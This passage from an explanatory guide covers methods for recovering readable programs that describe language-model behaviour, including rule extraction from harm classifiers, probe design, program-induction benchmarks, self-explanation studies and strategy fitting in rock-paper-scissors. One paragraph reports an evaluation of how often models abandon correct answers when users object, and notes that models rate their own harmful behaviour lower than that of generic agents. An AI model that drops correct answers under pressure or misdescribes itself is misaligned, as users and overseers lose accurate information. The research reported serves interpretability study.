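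Weighted sums can't express every simple rule either. The rule "if the applicant has a degree, look at the grades, otherwise look at the experience" can be written as a tree with four leaves, but no weighted sum of the three answers with a single cut-off can reproduce it.

A search may therefore fail to find a short program only because it used the wrong language. An analyst who grows a single tree for the prize rule would get thousands of branches and might conclude that the model's behaviour is hopelessly complicated. Numerical measures of complexity also depend on the choice of language. Halstead effort, for example, is calculated from a program's operators and operands.

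### When a language model judges the condition

Conditions written in plain code miss meaning, as the analyst's keywords missed the dead website. A language model can judge conditions that depend on meaning, but then part of what needed explaining is hidden inside the condition. A reader can't see from the program how the judging model decides that something "has stopped working". In the extreme case, the whole program is `ask("Is this message urgent?", message)`. If the judging model is also the target, the agreement rate will be close to perfect, but the program will explain nothing.

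One reply is that some questions are easier to answer than others. People probably agree more often on whether a website is down than on whether a message is urgent. If answers to the first question are enough to reproduce the model's labels, the analyst has learned something about which messages the model labels urgent, even though she doesn't know how any model recognises a broken website.

The weakness of this reply is that the program's text no longer determines what the program does. Wang and colleagues had different models run the same programs. On the hardest symbolic task, programs that GPT-4 had learned were 99.5% accurate when run by GPT-4, 74.5% by GPT-3.5 and 57.7% by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The inputs were symbols such as "A1", so ambiguous English is unlikely to be the main cause. Newer models would probably follow the instructions more reliably, but an agreement rate for such a program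 applies only to the judging model that ran it.

Another approach is to tie each condition to particular words. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extracted rules from two models that screen text for harm. One model wrongly flagged the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" Their method has another model suggest concepts for and against the verdict, such as "cutting off heads" and "culinary context". A separate technique estimates which words influenced the verdict, here "cut off" for it and "fish" and "cooking" against it, and the method discards any concept that these words don't support. It then merges the remaining concepts from many texts into general rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B".

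The study compared the concept rules, which test a text's meaning, with a decision tree over individual words, which plain code can evaluate. For Granite Guardian 3.2, the rules agreed with the model on an average of 85% of texts across seven data sets, and the tree on 52%. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, the averages were 78% for the rules and 80% for the tree.

Two of the data sets behind these averages, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, consist almost entirely of harmful requests, so a program that always returned "harmful" should score well on them. Without those two, the concept rules' lead on Granite Guardian shrinks from 32 points to 18. The word tree's good result on Llama Guard is also doubtful. On the data set XSTest, it agreed with the model 63% of the time but had an F1 of only 0.08, which suggests it labelled nearly everything harmless. The concept rules agreed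 slightly less often, at 60%, but had an F1 of 0.66.

People who studied the better rules did not predict the model's verdicts noticeably better. Eighteen employees of the researchers' company studied either the concept rules or the word tree, then predicted the model's verdict on ten prompts. Those with the concept rules were right 60% of the time and those with the word tree 58%, a difference that could easily be chance.

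An analyst can at least check that a condition means what it appears to mean. Zhong and colleagues observe that earlier work on such features tended to assume that models apply a description as a person would. To test this for "Is the tone polite?", the analyst could draw 200 messages, including plenty on which the judging model answered yes, and have two people answer the same question without seeing the model's answers or the target's labels. She could then compare the model's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other. If the people agree on 88% of messages and the model agrees with each of them on about 87%, the model applies "polite" much as they do. If those figures are 95% and 75%, the condition needs new wording or a more accurate name.

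She should also check which messages the judging model gets wrong. If it wrongly answers "polite" mainly for messages that the target favoured, then the condition is partly a copy of the target's verdict.

This check is needed even when the names are similar. Zhong and colleagues ran their method on encyclopedia entries that already had category labels. The learned condition "sports" matched the category "athlete" almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. But "literary works" matched "book" with an F1 of only 0.64, though most people would consider them near synonyms.

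The strictest test is to have people judge all the conditions and see whether the program still works. Wang and colleagues did something close to this with pictures of creatures from a video game. GPT-4V wrote programs that were 96% accurate when a Gemini model ran them and 90% accurate when people with no background in machine learning followed them by hand. The wording evidently contained most of the information needed to apply the programs.

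### Named features for the preferences of three models

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) looked for named features behind the preferences of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They collected 27,734 pairs of chatbot responses from three data sets of human preferences and had each model pick the better response in every pair. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, because a model's choice on those would mostly depend on which response was right.

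An embedding model converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and one response's list was subtracted from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses data as combinations of a few recurring patterns, then reduced these differences to 32 features. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature based on the five most extreme pairs. To check each description, GPT-5 mini judged which response in each of 100 other pairs fitted it better.

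Of the 32 descriptions, 18 passed a statistical test of whether the answers followed the feature better than chance. A description could therefore pass even if the answers disagreed with the feature in perhaps a third of the pairs. The feature was also strong in the 100 pairs tested, and the test used no human labels.

A weighted sum of the 32 features predicted the models' choices only modestly. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how often the sum was higher for a pair in which the model chose response A than for one in which it chose response B. Guessing would score 0.5, and the sum scored between 0.61 and 0.66, depending on the model. Fourteen of the features had no reliable name, so the named ones alone might predict even less well.

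The names did show differences between models and people. All three models tended to prefer responses about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and uncertainty. On legal and academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with the users' votes only about 30% of the time, so a program that reversed the vote would match the model on about 70% of pairs. GPT-5.1 favoured legal answers that clarified facts or formal procedures more than the voters did, and favoured those that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment less.

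Another version of the method predicted the choices much better. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each model's preference, then extracted 32 features from inside it. These features scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six had a description that passed the test. The researchers attribute the improvement to nonlinear relationships that a weighted sum of the original features can't express.

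There may also be a simpler reason. The neural network received the user's prompt along with the two responses, whereas the first method used only the difference between the responses. If a model prefers detail in answers to academic questions and brevity in answers to greetings, no fixed weight on "more detailed" will capture that preference, but a program could do so with one `if` statement that checks the prompt.

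## Gathering the model's answers

Once an analyst has chosen features and a language for her program, she needs answers from the target model. She can draw inputs at random from the input distribution, design probes on which rival programs disagree, or ask the model what rule it follows. Random inputs show how the model usually behaves, but two good programs rarely disagree on them. Probes test those disagreements directly, as long as she has thought of the right rivals. Asking the model takes a single message, but the rule it states may not be the one that produces its answers.

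### Separating two price limits

Tey and Jiang's program for Gemini's house decisions accepts only houses that cost less than $150,000. Suppose a second program is identical except that its limit is $155,000. For simplicity, suppose also that every house meets the conditions on size and distance, and that prices are spread evenly from $0 to $500,000. The programs then give different answers only for houses priced from $150,000 up to $155,000, which make up 1% of the total.

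A random house therefore has a 1% chance of separating the two programs, and the chance that `m` random houses all fail is 0.99 to the power `m`. For 100 houses, that is 37%. The analyst would need 299 houses for a 95% chance of getting at least one priced between the two limits, and about 1,500 if the limits were only $1,000 apart. But a single house chosen at $152,000 is enough. If Gemini would buy it, the program with the lower limit is wrong, and if not, the other one is.

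Expected information gain measures how much an input is likely to teach her. The idea goes back to a 1956 proposal by the statistician Dennis Lindley, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). It builds on entropy, `H`, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the analyst gives each rival program a probability `p`, then:

```
H  =  - (sum of p × log2 p over the rival programs)

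expected information gain of x  =  H now  -  average H after the target answers x
```

The average weights each possible answer by its probability. If the two house programs are equally plausible, `H` is 1 bit. At $152,000 they predict different answers, so each answer has a probability of one half. Either answer rules out one program and reduces the entropy to zero, so the expected information gain is 1 - 0 = 1 bit. At $90,000 both programs accept the house, so Gemini's answer can't distinguish them and the gain is zero. A house with a random price has a 1% chance of distinguishing the programs, so its expected gain is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 bits.

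The same calculation works for longer lists of rival programs. With 16 equally likely price limits, `H` is 4 bits. A price that eight programs accept and eight reject gives 1 bit, while a price that only one program rejects gives 0.34 bits. Four probes that each split the remaining programs evenly are enough to find the limit.

A real model's answers can vary from run to run, which complicates this. If Gemini follows its rule only 90% of the time at these prices, one answer about the $152,000 house gives 0.53 bits of information, so the analyst should ask several times.

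A more serious problem is that the calculation covers only the programs on her list. If Gemini uses price per square foot, its answer about the $152,000 house will depend on the size she happened to give the house, and she will discard one wrong program and keep another wrong one.

She also still needs random inputs to measure the agreement rate. If she tested only houses priced between $150,000 and $155,000, two programs that agree 99% of the time overall would never agree.

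### Automating the choice of probes

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) automates this procedure for hidden Python functions. A language model writes many candidate programs from a few examples, and the method runs them all on a fixed sample of inputs. Candidates that give the same outputs on the whole sample form one group, even if their code differs. The method then picks the input with the highest expected information gain, obtains the hidden function's output for it, and discards every candidate that gives a different output. It stops when one group holds more than half of the remaining probability.

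They prove a limit on the number of questions this takes. Suppose the correct group starts with probability `p`, no more than one half, and every answer is certain to provide at least `g` bits. The number of questions is then at most

```
(1/g) × log2( 1 / (2p) ), rounded down, plus 1
```

If the correct group starts with a probability of one in a thousand and each answer provides at least 0.7 bits, the limit is 13 questions. The candidates may have to run on thousands of inputs to expose small differences between them, but this takes little compute, and only the hidden function's answers are scarce. The proof doesn't guarantee the right result, because a wrong group that started with a higher probability may also fit every answer.

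Chan and Cotterell took their test functions from *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions from programming exercises. They compared their method with letting a language model choose its own inputs and stop when it was confident, using six fairly small models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When the learner started with ten examples, the method raised the share of functions recovered from 11% to 33% for Olmo3-7B, the largest gain, but lowered it from 26% to 23% for Ministral-8B.

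They also tried other ways of choosing inputs within their method. Inputs with the highest expected gain guaranteed an average of 0.70 to 0.99 bits each, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for inputs picked at random or for variety. Choosing inputs by expected gain reduced the number of questions needed, but the final programs were about equally accurate.

The candidate programs were probably the bottleneck. For all six models, the most probable group was correct far less often than its probability implied, so the method often stopped early on a wrong program. Choosing different inputs also can't help the method select the right program if the language model never writes it.

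### Recovering programs that exist

In the original CodeARC test, a learner started with ten input-output examples of a hidden function. It could request up to 20 more and submit two candidate programs to a testing tool, which searched for an input where the candidate's output differed from the hidden function's. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 52.7% of the functions, or 59.5% when it could see their names. Newer models have scored higher than all 18.

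Wei and colleagues also checked the first program that o3-mini wrote for each function. It matched all ten examples in 67.6% of cases but passed the testing tool's checks in only 38.9%, so about 42% of the programs that fitted every example were wrong. Letting o3-mini request 20 more examples raised its success rate only slightly, from 51.3% to 56.1%.

An earlier benchmark, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), showed that a learner can also test the wrong inputs. It contains more than 2,000 functions that resemble parts of a neural network. Some do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others respond to words on a particular topic, or give a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Agents built on language models could run each function on any input. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and often missed small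 regions where a function behaved differently.

GPT-4 correctly described 56% of the functions that respond to a topic when it chose all its own words, and 89% when it was given ten words, two of them on the topic. When the agents chose their own words, they tended to start with ones like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds only to spiders. For functions that look up facts, GPT-4 succeeded 78% of the time with its own inputs, 74% with supplied ones and 92% with both. An analyst studying a real model should therefore start with a broad sample of real inputs and design probes once she has some idea of what matters.

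In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked whether chosen inputs help because they are more informative. GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, had to work out three kinds of hidden rule: programs that turn a list into a number, rules for which strings of letters are allowed, and an equation from economics. They compared GPT-4o with Bayesian inference, an algorithm that updates the probability of each possible rule after every observation.

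With random data, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten observations, while the Bayesian algorithm kept improving up to 100. So GPT-4o had difficulty using the data it already had. It did better when it could choose further inputs. For example, one hidden rule allowed only strings with equal numbers of As and Bs followed by twice as many Cs. GPT-4o tried ABCCCC, which the rule forbids, and later ABCC, which it allows.

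Geng and colleagues then gave the inputs and outputs that GPT-4o had collected to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which did worse than the copy that had chosen the inputs. The same data helped Llama-3.3-70B about as much as random data or slightly more, but less than data Llama chose for itself. For the Bayesian algorithm, it was not consistently more informative than random data. Choosing inputs seems to help largely because the model can test its own current guess. Some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning, though, because the fresh copy of GPT-4o also lacked the analysis that the first copy had written between questions.

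The learner's score also depends on what it writes between questions. On the list programs, GPT-4o scored 43 out of 100 when it chose inputs without any analysis, 51 when it could analyse the data freely first, and 19 when it had to write its current guess as Python. On the equations, however, the Python version did best. Another version of GPT-4o scored the list programs by comparing the final description with the true rule, so these scores aren't agreement rates. Still, they suggest letting a learner reason in prose before it writes its guess as code.

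### Reconstructing game players

In all these tests the learner can run the target on any input, but in *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) it cannot. The 75 hidden targets are programs that language models wrote for tournaments. Each plays one of five games, including poker and a contest between snakes, and the longest has more than 400 lines. The learner watches the target play and writes a program that should make the same moves. It can also probe the target by writing opponents that steer the game into chosen situations.

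The score is based on how far the program's moves are from the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a much smaller error than folding. Each learner starts from a simple working program, and the score is the share of that program's distance it manages to remove:

```
recovery  =  1 - (distance of the learner's best program / distance of the starting program)
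```

For instance, a learner that reduces the distance from 0.50 to 0.14 scores 72%. Across twelve learners, the average score ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. The most targets any learner fully matched was seven of 75, reached by GPT-5.5 on a low reasoning setting. These scores are slightly high because they use the best program from any of five rounds. Depending on the learner, the final program was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of targets.

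The researchers ran four learners both with and without probes. The table shows the average distance that remained, so lower is better.

| Learner | With probes | Without probes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Rahmani and colleagues report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of learner and game, mostly for the two stronger learners, but their table of distances shows a larger, and therefore worse, distance with probes in five of the 20. Many differences are small, and in three games the results varied so much between repeated runs that small differences mean little. DeepSeek improved most clearly, with gains in all five games.

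Poor probes may explain why some learners gained nothing. GPT-5 designed a snake that would avoid walls and occupied squares, so that the game would last longer and put the target in more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still or did nothing. Tey and Jiang's probing agent only had to pick inputs, but a learner here has to write a working program before it can probe the target.

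Every target in these tests has an exact program, except for some of the FIND functions, which a neural network computes. Most targets also give the same answer every time. Learners still failed to recover many of them, so a low agreement rate on a real model may just mean that the search failed.

An analyst can estimate how likely this is by testing her learner on hidden programs of her own. These programs should take the same kind of input as her real task and be about as long as the program she hopes to find. If the learner recovers nearly all of them from the same number of questions, a poor result on the real model probably has another cause, such as missing features or varying answers. If it recovers only half, she can conclude little from the poor result.

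Published scores are a poor substitute for such a test, because the RevengeBench targets are much longer than most explanatory programs and the results depend heavily on the learner's set-up. For example, GPT-5.5's remaining distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08 when it used a more capable coding tool and a higher reasoning setting.

### Asking the model for its rule

The company with the support messages could also ask its model what makes a message urgent. The answer might mention something the analyst overlooked, such as threats to cancel, but a model can follow a rule without being able to state it.

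Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested this with simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Their dataset, ArticulateRules, consists of short strings of words labelled true or false. A model first had to label new strings correctly, including some altered to reveal whether it was using a slightly different rule. For a rule about the word "paris", one altered string contained "parisian". The model then had to state the rule in its own words.

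For the three rules that each model followed best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 only 7%. The researchers also trained GPT-3 until it followed ten rules with more than 90% accuracy, even on altered strings, but it failed to state any of them in 200 attempts. After further training on correct statements of other rules, it still failed to state seven of the ten.

GPT-4's much better result doesn't show that it had any insight into its own workings, because it could have worked out the rule from the labelled examples in the prompt, as an outside reader would. The researchers call success on their test necessary but not sufficient for a faithful self-explanation.

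More recent models have the same limitation. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

The correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, not significantly different from 0.24. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, 0.35. The models appeared to be describing AI systems in general, though they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15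 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

Training can improve how well a model describes itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used experiments on a model to produce correct explanations, then trained a copy of the model to predict them. In one task, the model answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: B". The copy had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. In another task, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activations with those from a different sentence, and the copy had to predict the effect on the output.

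| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same training | 58% | 54% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 9% | 5% |

The untrained model rarely predicted that a hint had affected its answer. The trained copy did better than Llama, which fits the researchers' view that a model has privileged access to its own internals. In the hint task there may be a simpler explanation, because a copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint and report that answer. In a third task, models described what single features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to. The older Llama-3-8B did as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and both did better than Qwen3-8B, which suggests that closely related models share the advantage.

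Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but changed the behaviour itself, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the target model unchanged and training only a copy of it. But each of their explanations covers a single input or feature, so an analyst would have to combine many of them into a rule for a whole task. They write that when the stakes are high, such explanations must always be validated by more rigorous methods.

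One rigorous way to test a stated rule that covers a whole task is to run it and compare its output with the model's answers. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), GPT-4 was given labelled sets of objects, stated the rule it had inferred, and labelled a new set. The researchers checked whether the stated rule would produce the same labels as GPT-4. They treated the rule's correctness as a separate question.

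A few test inputs are not enough for this check. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes two calls to a model with the same prompt. The model gave the same answers to the test questions both times, but the rules it stated disagreed on 450 other valid inputs. If the model's behaviour was the same in both calls, at least one of the stated rules must be wrong about some of those inputs.

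The company's analyst could turn her model's statement into a program, run it on held-out messages, and check whether it agrees with the model's labels as often as the program she fitted herself. She should also ask a different model, which has seen none of the labels, to guess what an AI system would treat as urgent. If the guessed rule agrees with the labels just as often, she has learned nothing specific to her model from its statement. She can still use either rule to design probes. If one mentions threats to cancel, she can take 50 messages that the model labelled "not urgent", add a sentence threatening to cancel, and count how many labels change.

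## Programs fitted to play in a repeated game

The support company's model labels each message on its own, so a program that describes it needs no memory. In a repeated game, a player's next move can depend on every earlier round and may be partly random. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that predict how people and language models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. They had a language model write the programs, then compared the code fitted to people with the code fitted to each model.

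### The players and their opponents

A player who chooses among the three moves at random gives an opponent no pattern to exploit, but also can't take advantage of an opponent's pattern. The opponents here are 15 simple computer players, or bots, all with patterns that can be exploited. Seven follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's previous move. The other eight count patterns in the other player's moves, predict the next one and play the move that beats it. A win scores 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

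The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. Wang and colleagues had four language models each play 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices per model. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, all since superseded.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. They picked up the bots' patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect it couldn't make good use of a long history.

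### Predicting moves that vary

Most of the programs described so far return a single answer for each input. Suppose a player throws rock 80% of the time, and paper and scissors 10% each. A program that always returns "rock" reaches the noise ceiling of 80% accuracy, but doesn't capture how often the player throws paper or scissors. A program that returns a probability for each throw can capture this, as well as how the probabilities change from round to round.

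Wang and colleagues score such programs by normalised likelihood:

```
normalised likelihood  =  (p1 × p2 × ... × pn) to the power 1/n
```

Here `p1` is the probability the program gave to the player's actual move in the first predicted round, and so on. If a program gives the actual moves probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, it scores 0.43. A program that gives every move a probability of one third always scores 0.333. A program that rules out a move scores zero if the player makes it even once.

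In the long run, a program scores best when its probabilities equal the player's own. For the player who prefers rock, that best score is only 0.53, so likelihood has a noise ceiling too. The program that Wang and colleagues chose for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, about the same as a program that always narrows the next move to two equally likely options. That could be close to Gemini's ceiling or well below it. Researchers can find out by sending the model the same game history many times and measuring how much its answers vary. They can't do this with a person, who would remember the earlier attempts.

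### Evolving the code

The search method comes from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. In FunSearch, a language model writes a program, and a computer runs and scores it. A database stores the programs so that good ones can appear in later prompts for the model to improve. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics.

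Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch to explain how people and animals learn from rewards. Their programs outperformed the best existing models for all three species they studied. The original FunSearch had no numerical parameters to fit to data, as *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) points out, and Castro and colleagues' version did. Wang and colleagues took over this procedure, but used FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, and scored programs on simplicity as well as fit. Their search works like this:

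1. Start with a template that gives all three moves the same probability in every round.
2. Show Gemini 2.5 Flash a parent program, some other earlier programs and their scores, and ask it to edit the parent so that it scores better.
3. Fit the new program's parameters, at most ten numbers, by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each number in the direction that makes the players' actual moves more probable.
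4. Score the program, store it, choose another parent and repeat.

They score the fit by cross-validation. They split the games into two halves, fit the parameters to one half and calculate the likelihood of the other, then swap the halves, so every score comes from held-out games.

The language model therefore determines which kinds of quantity matter, and gradient descent finds their values. This approach would have helped with the misplaced cut-offs in Tey and Jiang's grade calculator. But gradient descent needs scores that change smoothly, so the sharp cut-offs would have to become gradual during fitting.

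The evolutionary part of the search may matter less than its name suggests. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. Asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did at least as well on six. When the researchers reformulated one problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method improved on the old record by far more than AlphaEvolve had. For a study of behaviour, this suggests that the prompt and the program's inputs could affect the result more than the details of the evolution.

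### Trading fit for simplicity

To measure complexity, Wang and colleagues use Halstead effort, a rough estimate from software engineering of how hard a program is to understand. Operators are symbols such as `+` and `=`, and operands are the variables and numbers they act on. If `N1` and `N2` are the total numbers of operators and operands, and `n1` and `n2` are the numbers of different ones, then:

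```
volume      =  (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)
difficulty  =  (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)
effort      =  volume × difficulty
```

The line `x = a + b` has a Halstead effort of 11.6. Adding one more operation on an existing variable, as in `x = a + b * a`, roughly triples the effort to 36.2. But the measure doesn't depend on what the symbols mean. Enlarging a table from three entries to 27 adds only a few symbols, so Halstead effort hardly penalizes large tables.

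Fit trades off against simplicity. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) applied a later version of the method to people, monkeys, rats and flies. Programs selected for fit alone had about 13 times the Halstead effort of models hand-written by experts, and the researchers found them too long and repetitive to interpret. Further searches for simpler programs cut the effort to 10–30% of that level. Of the 58 programs, simplified or not, 54 predicted choices significantly better than the experts' models.

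The programs worth considering lie on the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, between fit and simplicity. A program is on this curve if no other program beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. Wang and colleagues chose the simplest program on the curve whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best.

This is a sensible way to get readable code, but a difference of 0.005 is larger than it looks. At a score of about 0.49, the better program makes each actual move about 1% more probable on average. Over a 300-round game, that makes the full sequence of moves about 21 times more probable, and the evaluation set had 150 games for each language model. So the discarded complexity probably describes something real about how the model plays, and the chosen program summarizes its main habits.

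### How well the programs fit

For comparison, Wang and colleagues fitted three other kinds of model. The first was the Nash equilibrium, game theory's prescription for two perfectly rational players, which in this game means choosing at random. The second came from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play. In this model, moves become more attractive if they have worked well or would have. Wang and colleagues extended it to keep separate scores for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. The third was a recurrent neural network, which processes the game round by round and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory.

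The best-fitting evolved programs predicted all five kinds of player better than the Nash and behavioural models did. They predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the neural network did, and predicted the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to neural networks being more prone to overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training games.

The network may instead have been too small. The versions tested had only 8 or 16 units in each of one or two memory layers, so they could carry forward at most 32 numbers. Even the simplified programs for the three models on which the network did worse carry 38, 38 and 57 numbers. Kasenberg and colleagues tried up to 128 units, and the largest size worked best on three of their five data sets. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the programs captured everything a flexible network could find.

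Wang and colleagues also tested each simplified program on the other players' games. They refitted the parameters each time, so any difference had to come from the code. The human program predicted every language model worse than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's games, the reported gap was zero, so some of the differences between these three programs may not reflect differences between the models.

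As a further check, they gave each program the real history of a game, drew a move from its probabilities in every round, and calculated how often those moves would have won. These win rates were close to the players' real ones, especially against the fixed-rule bots. Because the program always received the real history, its errors couldn't build up. Kasenberg and colleagues used a harder test, in which programs continued from their own simulated choices.

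### Larger tables of the opponent's moves

All five simplified programs combine two tables. The value table records how well each move has worked, usually separately for different situations, and the opponent table records which moves the opponent tends to make. The main finding is about the size of the opponent table.

| Player | Entries in opponent table | Entries in value table | Updates values of moves not played |
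|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 27 | No |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 27 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 27 | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |

A table with three entries records how often the opponent plays each move. A table with nine records how often each move follows each possible previous move, and one with 27 records how often it follows each possible pair of previous moves. A bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so its pattern doesn't appear in the three-entry table. The nine-entry table soon shows that paper follows rock. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents.

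The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The human program can also exploit the cycling bot, because its value table depends on the player's own previous move and the opponent's recent moves. If the opponent's latest move carries enough weight, the program can learn that scissors is a good move after the opponent plays rock. It would learn this slowly, because it updates only the move it played, whereas an opponent table gains information every round. The human win rates do show slow learning. But unlike the Gemini programs, the human program also doesn't use what other moves would have earned, which would slow its learning too.

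To distinguish between these explanations, one could cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's opponent table to three entries, refit the program and measure how much the likelihood falls. Kasenberg and colleagues ran many such tests automatically, deleting or simplifying one operation at a time. In one program for human choices, a line appeared to adjust an option's value gradually after each reward. In the tests, replacing the old value with the latest reward worked as well, which suggests short-term memory more than gradual learning.

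The labels for smaller habits also need checking against the code. Wang and colleagues list "stickiness", a bias towards repeating one's last move, in every program except GPT 5.1's. In the human program, the `stickiness_bias` parameter changes the score of the move before last. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's program, the corresponding term always lowers the score of the last move, which discourages repetition.

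People also played under harder conditions than the language models, which received a transcript of all earlier rounds before every move and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round as it happened and had to remember earlier rounds. With a transcript, they might well notice which move follows which. The human program also uses a single set of parameters for everybody, so it describes an average over people who may have played quite differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect expert players to model their opponents in more sophisticated ways.

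### The ideas the search started with

Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses and don't claim to have found the players' actual mechanisms. The programs also depend on what Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that wrote them, had already learned. The search prompt described the model as a renowned expert in behavioural game theory with a deep knowledge of psychology. It asked for "computational models of human behavior", and the paper gives no separate prompt for the language models' games. This fits poorly with the study's aim of not limiting itself to models designed for people.

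By contrast, the language models used in the early FunSearch work had no advanced knowledge of the problem, according to Alex Novikov, one of its developers. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he credits the results to "hill climbing in the code space". When programs are fitted to behaviour, prior knowledge clearly affects the outcome. In *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior*, an early report on their work with rats, Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that prompts which described the data and suggested reinforcement learning led to better-fitting programs than uninformative prompts did. Knowledge of psychology can thus help a search find a good program, but it can also result in programs that describe any regularity in psychology's usual terms.

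The template also favours programs that use values or rewards, because it gives every program a `reward` after each round. In rock-paper-scissors, the two moves already determine the reward, so this input adds no information. The prompt for the language models that played the game mentioned only wins, ties and losses, not points. A program that just listed the reply to each situation might predict their moves equally well without any values or rewards.

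In one of two robustness checks in the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten and retested the Gemini 2.5 Flash program. Its likelihood fell from 0.491 to 0.462. They call this a relatively minor decline, but it removes 18% of the program's lead over random guessing. If the players' prompt still left out the points, Gemini had no information about the change, and the drop may come from a line in the program written for the old payoffs. With rewards ten times as large, that line would assign 7.75 to a real win, while the program still assigned 1 to a missed win. The check also doesn't test whether a search with different starting ideas would find the same structure.

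The other check was whether the same concepts recur across the trade-off curves for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the ideas in each program, and the researchers searched the summaries for key phrases. Most of the programs that fitted well modelled the opponent, and nearly all learned values from rewards, so the chosen programs are not unusual. But the programs on a curve were not discovered independently, since the same model wrote them all, often by editing earlier ones, and also labelled them. The check also covered only whether a program modelled the opponent, which the human and Gemini programs both do, and not the size of the table, which differs between them.

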